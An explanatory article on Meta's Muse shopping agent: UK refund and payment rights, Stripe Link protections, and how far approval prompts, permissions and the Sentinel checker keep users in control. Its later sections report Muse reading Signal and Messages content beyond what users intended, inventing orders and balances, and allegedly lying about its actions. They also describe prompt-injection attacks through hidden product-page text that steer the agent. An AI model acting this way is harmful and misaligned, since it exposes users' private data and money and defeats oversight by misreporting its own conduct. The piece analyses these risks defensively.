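The protections that Meta announced in the US offer free cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. British users can't claim them, because Stripe's *Onelink Purchase Protections* (2026) restricts the scheme to residents of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Its use of the British brand name could easily lead someone in the UK to think they are covered.

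The Link version for American customers has the same restriction, and even there not every purchase qualifies. Insurers provide the cover, and Stripe can end the scheme at any time.

Link separately considers refunds for claims of fraud and for some payment errors, including double charges, charges made after the customer disconnects the agent, and payments processed without the customer's biometric approval. Customers should normally ask the shop for a refund first, and must apply to Link within 120 days. Link pays no more than $500 per transaction.

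This wouldn't cover the size 3 shoes, because Link won't review claims where the agent chose a different product, shop or option from the one the user intended. Link says users are responsible for their agent's purchases and tells them to contact the agent's platform, which for Muse is Meta.

Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) also identifies the shop, not Stripe or the AI platform, as the seller. The terms generally limit Stripe's liability to $200 or the price of the order, whichever is higher, but give priority to local consumer law. These limits therefore don't reduce what a British shop or bank may owe the customer.

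### UK payment and refund rights

British banks must usually apply strong customer authentication to online card payments. The bank checks two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check must also be specific to the payment's amount and recipient. Some small or low-risk payments are exempt.

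When a bank requires its own check, Stripe's system can pause the payment for 3D Secure, in which shoppers often confirm the payment in their banking app. A British user may have to approve the same pair of shoes twice, once for Muse and once for the bank. The bank's check helps prevent card fraud, but it covers only the £50 and the recipient, not details of the order such as the shoe size.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the working day after it learns of the payment. It can investigate if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. Customers should report the payment as soon as they notice it, and no later than 13 months after it left their account. If the bank disputes the claim, it must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily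 enough.

These rules would help if Muse paid without asking. They probably wouldn't help the parent in the example, who agreed to pay that shop £50.

Another rule covers some payments that the customer agreed to without knowing the exact amount. The customer can ask the bank for a refund within eight weeks if the shop took more than they could reasonably have expected. A grocery substitution that adds £2 wouldn't qualify, but an unexplained £40 increase might.

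If the shoes are the wrong size, the parent's best option is to use the 14-day right to cancel. After telling the shop, they have another 14 days to send the shoes back. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the buyer usually pays for return postage unless the shop offers free returns. If that postage costs £4, the parent pays £4 for Muse's mistake and has to make a trip to the post office.

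This right has exceptions, including personalised goods and food that spoils quickly. It also applies only to purchases from businesses. Someone who lets Muse buy a second-hand bike from a private seller on Facebook Marketplace can't cancel just because the frame is too small.

The parent has stronger rights if Muse ordered size 2 and the shop sent size 3. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, they can reject the shoes within 30 days for a full refund, and the shop must pay the reasonable cost of returning them.

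Buyers can also cancel if a shop misses a delivery date that they had told it was essential. If a buyer tells Muse that the shoes must arrive by 4 January, but Muse doesn't tell the shop, the buyer may have to give the shop more time before cancelling.

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also protects credit card users by making the card company jointly responsible with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, so the £50 shoes aren't covered. A £200 basket of ten £20 presents wouldn't be covered either, because the limits apply to the price of each item.

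For cheaper items and debit card purchases, customers can ask their bank for a chargeback, in which the bank tries to recover the money from the shop's bank. Chargeback is part of the card companies' rules and isn't a legal right. It can help with faulty goods or a parcel that never arrives, but is unlikely to when a shop sends exactly what Muse ordered.

It is less clear whether Section 75 covers an expensive item that Muse buys with a virtual card. A claim depends on an arrangement between the credit card company and the seller, and an intermediary can break that connection, as sometimes happens with PayPal purchases. With Link, the user's real card appears to fund the virtual card, which then pays the shop. Link says a shop may refund the temporary virtual card, after which Link may have to return the money to the customer's original payment method.

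Section 75 might still apply, but a card company could use that to dispute a claim. For a £400 laptop, it would be sensible to use Muse to find the product and then pay the shop directly with a credit card.

### Who pays for a mistake the user approved

If Muse buys the wrong thing, the user bears the loss at first. The shop has supplied what Muse ordered, the bank has made a payment the user approved, and Link's refunds don't cover the agent's bad choices. A user who can cancel may lose only the return postage, but if Muse books a non-refundable £180 flight for the wrong day, they could lose the full fare.

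A shopper would also struggle to escape the contract by blaming Muse. English law can treat an automated system as a tool of the person using it, so an order it places can still bind that person. The shopper might have a better argument if the shop knew about the mistake when it accepted the order, but a shop has no reason to question an order for an ordinary pair of size 3 shoes.

That leaves a possible claim against Meta. The Consumer Rights Act requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill. Someone who pays for a Muse subscription could argue that ordering the wrong size breaks that rule. A free user would first have to show that the rule applies to them, perhaps by arguing that Meta received their data in exchange for the service.

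What counts as reasonable care for an AI agent is also unclear. Even a carefully built agent will sometimes order the wrong size, so one mistake may not prove that Meta was careless. Meta could also argue that the user had a chance to spot the mistake. That argument would be fair if the approval prompt clearly showed the wrong size, but much weaker if it showed the right size or no size at all. A screenshot of the prompt is worth taking before approving an expensive purchase.

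Prompt injection makes the question harder. Suppose a seller hides text on a product page that makes Muse choose a £90 pair over a £50 pair, and the parent approves the £90. UK law bans businesses from misleading consumers, but here the seller misled the software and the parent never saw the text. A court might well decide that misleading a consumer's agent counts as misleading the consumer. A seller could contest that, though, because the ban wasn't written with this situation in mind.

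Spending budgets would raise another problem. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises an option to approve a budget and let the agent handle the individual purchases. Muse currently asks about each purchase, but Meta could offer budgets later. Suppose a parent approved £200 for presents on a list, and Muse spent £150 of it on a drone that wasn't on the list. UK payment law lets people consent to a series of payments in advance, so the bank could argue that the drone was within the budget. The parent could reply that they had agreed only to the presents on the list. The regulations don't settle who is right.

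## Whether approval prompts keep the user in control

Approval prompts give users control over what Muse buys, as long as they read the prompts, but much less control over what Muse reads. In the best-documented failure so far, Muse reminded a Meta employee about a private message in an app she hadn't connected to it.

### How Sentinel decides when to ask

Sentinel checks every action Muse proposes before it reaches the internet. The two run on the same virtual machine, but Meta separates them at the system level, so Muse shouldn't be able to switch Sentinel off or rewrite its rules, even if it has badly misunderstood the errand.

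According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel compares whatever is about to leave the machine with existing policies. A policy might allow Muse to search a particular shop's website. If a policy covers the action, Sentinel lets it through without asking the user. Otherwise it can block the action or send the user an approval prompt. Some policies come from the user and others from Meta's system, so Muse can do some things under rules the user never set.

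Sentinel couldn't sensibly prompt the user to approve every request that leaves the machine. Opening a web page sends such a request, and a search for one present, such as a marking pencil, might open a hundred pages, which would mean more prompts than anyone would answer.

Meta sends the prompts straight to the user without passing them through Muse's AI model, so an agent misled by a deceptive web page can't reword or hide them. But some of the facts in a prompt may still come from Muse. When Muse tries to send an email, Sentinel has the actual message and the recipient's address. When Muse orders shoes, the data leaving the machine may be little more than a product code and a click on "Pay now", and some software has to turn that into "size 3". Link's spend request, for example, includes a description that the agent writes.

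A separate checker is still a big improvement on trusting an agent to remember to ask. Axios cites the case of Summer Yue, a Meta employee who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and then reported that it had deleted files from her Mac. Her experience shows that someone who works at an AI company can lose control of an agent, but it isn't evidence about Muse, which is a different product.

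Meta's engineering post *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) is meant to give people a sense of "how — and how much" they can trust the agent. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse's design keeps trusted data away from the internet and from the part of the agent that can take actions. If that separation works, a mistake in one part of the agent shouldn't expose everything the user has stored.

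### Which actions need approval every time

Besides emails and purchases, Muse needs approval for money transfers, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet.

Reports seem to conflict on whether users can turn off approval prompts. GeekRadar, citing Meta's UK guide to permissions, reports that every purchase needs its own approval. But the BBC, which tested Muse before the UK launch, found that users can give it more autonomy in its settings.

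Both are probably right, because Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks without asking once the user has authorised them. More autonomy would then mean fewer interruptions while Muse reads an inbox or searches a shop, but the user would still have to approve each purchase separately, whatever the setting.

| Action | What the user allows first | Does Muse ask each time? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a public website | Nothing beyond the errand itself | No |
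| Reading a connected inbox | Permission to read | No, once the user has authorised it |
| Sending an email | Permission to send | Yes, by default |
| Buying something | A way to pay | Yes, for every purchase |
| Adding a calendar entry | Access to the calendar | Unclear |
| Deleting a file or an email | Access to the account | Unclear |

Email is the least clear case. Meta says that Muse checks before it sends a message, and also that people can choose whether it may send on their behalf. The simplest explanation is that users first allow Muse to send email, and it still asks them to approve each message. They might be able to turn off that check for routine replies. Users can test this by asking Muse to send two emails to their own address and seeing whether the second needs approval.

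Deleting a message can do as much harm as sending one. A parent who asks Muse to tidy the school inbox may not want it to decide which messages are clutter. Until it is clear that Muse asks before deleting anything, read-only access is safer.

### Permissions, the activity log and browser takeover

Users exercise most of their control before any prompt appears, when they decide what Muse is allowed to access. They can limit a permission by task or time, and they can set narrower permissions within a single service.

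The narrowest permission that still allows the errand is usually best. To find out when a parcel will arrive, Muse needs permission to read email for a week or so, but not to send it. If a seller's message contained instructions to forward the customer's address, the lack of permission to send should stop Muse even if the customer noticed nothing, whereas an approval prompt works only if the customer makes the right choice.

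Permissions that expire give limited protection because Muse has a memory. Once its access to an inbox ends, it can't read new messages, but it may still retain information from old ones. Anyone who connects an account for a single errand is safer disconnecting it afterwards and telling Muse to forget details it no longer needs.

People also have to understand what they are agreeing to. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly once people give them access to a lot of personal data. A screen that requests access to an inbox can't list everything an agent might later find there or do with it.

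The activity log lets users check the agent's past and planned actions, as well as its permissions. The planned actions are the most useful part, since a user who spots a mistake there can stop the action. Once the agent has acted, the user can correct a calendar entry but can't unsend an email to a head teacher.

A log is also better evidence of what Muse did than Muse's own explanation, because a language model can give a convincing but false account of its actions. A user who doubts Muse's account that it didn't open a message can check the log instead of asking again. The system has to record events as they happen, because a summary that Muse wrote later could repeat the same error.

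Users can also watch the browser, take over from Muse or stop the task. This gives them the most direct control, and someone booking an expensive flight may well want to watch the last few pages. But watching a whole search would defeat the purpose of handing it over.

### Do people approve by reflex?

The main objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Meta's executives acknowledged this risk to Axios.

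Users could get into the habit of approving prompts without reading them. Suppose Muse sends someone 200 prompts in a year and two of them contain a mistake. If that person approves all 200 without reading them, they make the right choice 99% of the time, so they have little reason to start reading.

The best figures on agents come from programming. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Those users may have been approving by reflex, but careful users would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were reasonable. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many bad requests people approved.

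Anthropic had published a second set of figures in February. New users let the coding agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

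With experience, many people seem to stop checking each step and instead watch for signs of trouble, so they aren't simply becoming careless. This can work well for a programmer who has the agent open on the screen and can usually undo a bad change to the code. But a shopper who has gone to bed can't interrupt the agent, and a sent email or a non-refundable ticket is much harder to undo.

Research on browser warnings shows how much a warning's design matters. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about website security certificates, but only 33% of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software.

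People therefore respond to some warnings. One explanation the researchers considered was that Firefox remembered which sites a user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. A warning about a dangerous website also differs from a request to buy something the user has asked for, which is tempting to approve because the user wants the item.

This research gives some support to Meta's remedy of prompting less often and only for sensitive actions. If Meta cut the 200 prompts in the earlier example to 40 and kept the two that contain mistakes, one prompt in 20 would contain a mistake instead of one in 100, and users would have more reason to read each one.

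Under this remedy, though, Muse would have made either of those two mistakes without asking if Meta had classed the action as low-risk, and the user would have lost the chance to refuse. Even an invitation in a shared calendar can cause trouble if it gives the grandparents the wrong date. Meta has to judge correctly which actions are low-risk for a very wide range of families.

The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same trade-off between security and friction for the user. It also treats security as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share. That is reasonable up to a point, but Meta designs the prompts, decides how often they appear and can measure how people respond, while a household has only the prompt in front of it.

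### What Meta's employees reported

Six days before Muse launched in Britain, Reuters published the most detailed account so far of Muse doing things that people didn't want. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees, many from a group where staff flag problems to the team building the agent.

One employee had been getting regular messages from Muse about tides and weather for fishing. This month's also included two bank balances, from Capital One and Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared it was sending him somebody else's information. Other staff received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for and orders they hadn't placed.

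Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning the AI model had made the information up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to real people.

If Muse made up the balances, its messages are unreliable, but users can protect themselves by checking with their bank. If the balances were real, the separation between users' virtual machines had failed, and the account holder could not have prevented it. Approval prompts offer no protection in either case, because Muse was only sending a message to its own user.

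At Christmas, a shopper misled by the false messages about orders may not buy a present because they believe Muse has already ordered it. Another might needlessly cancel a card after seeing an order they don't recognise. These messages are different from unauthorised charges, and the shop's confirmation or the bank statement will show whether an order exists.

The clearest case involves Signal, a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decrypt messages. On an employee's personal phone, Muse reminded her to reply to a Signal message from her sister. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to access notifications on Android phones.

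An app that can read notifications may see messages from many other apps, none of which the user has connected. Encryption doesn't prevent this. It protects a message on its way to the phone, but the phone then has to display the message, and a notification often includes the text.

Reuters tried to reproduce this with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it used its access to notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with accessibility tools designed to help disabled people operate a computer. Both times it bypassed Meta's own tool for connecting apps and relied on permissions from the initial setup.

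The test confirms that Muse could access private messages, but it doesn't show how often Muse reads them unasked, because the testers, unlike the employee, had asked it to look. Roberts told Reuters that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be technically true if users accept a request for notifications during setup, but few would realise that they were letting Muse read their private messages. Roberts's statement also seems to conflict with the colleague's finding that the permission was on by default.

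A similar complaint came from outside the company. Reuters reports that a columnist for Inc. magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac, and that Apple then changed its operating system to give people more control over agents' use of data. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* appears to describe the same case, and also accuses Muse of lying about what it was doing. If Muse did lie, that is a good reason to rely on the activity log over the agent's own explanation.

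Sentinel may have had little chance to prevent any of this. Meta describes it as checking what leaves the virtual machine, but the problem in these cases was what came in from the user's phone or laptop. Such a check can stop Muse from forwarding a private message to a stranger, but not from reading it.

Two dozen posts aren't enough to establish a failure rate, because staff wrote many of them in a group for reporting problems, and nobody outside Meta knows how many employees used Muse without trouble. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) and *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) add no separate evidence, since both retell the Reuters report. Even rare faults matter in a product this size. If one in 10,000 of Muse's 11 million North American users had a similar problem, that would be 1,100 people.

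British users can check for the notification problem themselves. Android's settings list the apps that can read notifications, and a Mac's privacy settings list those that can record the screen or use accessibility tools. Signal can also hide names and message text in its notifications. Using Muse only through a web browser should avoid giving it these permissions.

### Prompts as a defence against planted instructions

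Prompt injection is another reason for Meta to ask for approval, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may be working for someone else. Mathrubhumi reports that in tests before the US launch, these attacks occasionally got past Muse's guardrails. "Occasionally" could mean one attempt in ten or one in a thousand, and the difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to connect an inbox.

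Research on other systems suggests that no filter will catch every attack. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published tests of 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero. Both defences and attacks have improved since then.

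Meta had already published a way to limit the damage, called the Agents Rule of Two. It lists three properties that are dangerous in combination: the agent reads material from untrusted sources, can reach private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside world. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these at once until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

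The school errand can easily give Muse all three properties. Muse reads untrusted material, because anyone can email a parent, and it has access to a private inbox. If it can also reply to the school, it can communicate with the outside world. Meta's own rule then requires a person or some other reliable check to supervise it, which is the role of Sentinel and the approval prompts.

A parent can reduce the risk by limiting the ways a planted instruction could get information out, for example by letting Muse only read the inbox and write to a private calendar. Some risk remains because Muse still has a browser, and visiting a website can itself send information. Sentinel has to control that route, because a parent won't inspect every web address.

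Approval prompts work best when the attacker wants something that looks strange. If Muse is looking for shoes and asks to email a list of contacts to an unknown address, most people will refuse. Prompts are much weaker when the attacker wants something close to the original errand. A shopper who asked for a coat will see nothing odd in a request to buy one, even if hidden text steered Muse towards that seller.

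Approval prompts don't help if the user has already authorised the action. Suppose a parent has let Muse share calendar entries with the family without asking. Text in an email could then lead Muse to share an entry with misleading details, and Sentinel would find a policy that allowed it. Users who grant a standing permission should consider what Muse could do with it if misled.

### Missing prompts and misleading prompts

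Muse can act without showing an approval prompt, or it can show one that gives the user the wrong information. Meta would have to fix these faults in different ways.

The employee in the Signal case never got a prompt about the app, so clearer wording at the checkout wouldn't have helped her. Meta could turn off access to notifications by default, explain during setup that this access includes messages from other apps, and ask again the first time Muse reads one. Users can also remove permissions they don't need.

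If an approval prompt is misleading, for example because it describes size 3 school shoes as size 2, asking a second time would only repeat the error. Meta would do better to take the item, size, seller, delivery date and total directly from the shop's checkout, or to show a picture of the page. Software could also compare the basket with the original request and warn a parent who asked for size 2 that the shoes are size 3.

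An agent that tells people about orders they never placed could plausibly misdescribe a real order in an approval prompt, though Reuters doesn't describe a purchase prompt that misled anyone. Before approving anything expensive, it is worth opening the browser view and checking the basket itself.

Either fault would also weaken Meta's case for holding users responsible for the agent's actions. Muse's terms do this, according to Reuters, although Meta revised the UK version before the launch.

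Testers could measure how well the prompts work by putting deliberate mistakes into them. They could ask several hundred people to approve a series of ordinary purchases, occasionally with the wrong size, an unfamiliar seller or a late delivery date, and count how many mistakes people catch. Some participants should see their first mistake after five prompts and others after 50. If the second group catches fewer mistakes, that would be good evidence of reflexive approval. A separate group should get prompts that leave out the size, to show how much of the failure comes from the design rather than inattention.

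Missing prompts need a different test, because participants can't report a question they never saw. Testers would have to give Muse a fixed set of permissions, record everything it read and did, and compare that record with what users believed they had allowed. Meta already has the activity logs, and it could find out what users believe by asking new ones, a week after setup, which of their apps they think Muse can read.
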